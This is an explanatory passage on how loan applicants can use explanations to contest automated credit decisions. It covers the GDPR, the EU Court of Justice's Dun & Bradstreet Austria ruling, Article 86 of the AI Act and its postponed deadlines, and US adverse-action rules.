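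Using an explanation to dispute a decision avoids some of the difficulties with trust. A loan applicant is disputing one decision, so it doesn't matter that the explanation gives little information about the next one. The model may draw on far more information about defaults, but the applicant knows more about their own job. A conflict of interest with the bank is a reason to ask for an explanation rather than an objection to having one. A misleading explanation would still do harm, because it would lead the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

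When an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on people, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding, and legal scholars argued for years about whether such a right existed.

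The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that the customer could not afford it. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

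The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision is "based solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an officer sign each refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in this respect because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The Act classes most systems for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Those affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that month postponed the Act's duties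 for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, applicants may not be able to use it before then.

In the United States, lenders must give applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

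None of these laws guarantees that a complaint will succeed, and an explanation can even discourage people from complaining. In the court experiment, people who received explanations were less inclined to appeal. To help the applicant, the bank's letter should state the facts the bank relied on, where they came from, how to correct them, and who has the power to change the decision. If the corrected job history brings the estimated risk below 20%, the applicant can get the loan without trusting the model any more than before.
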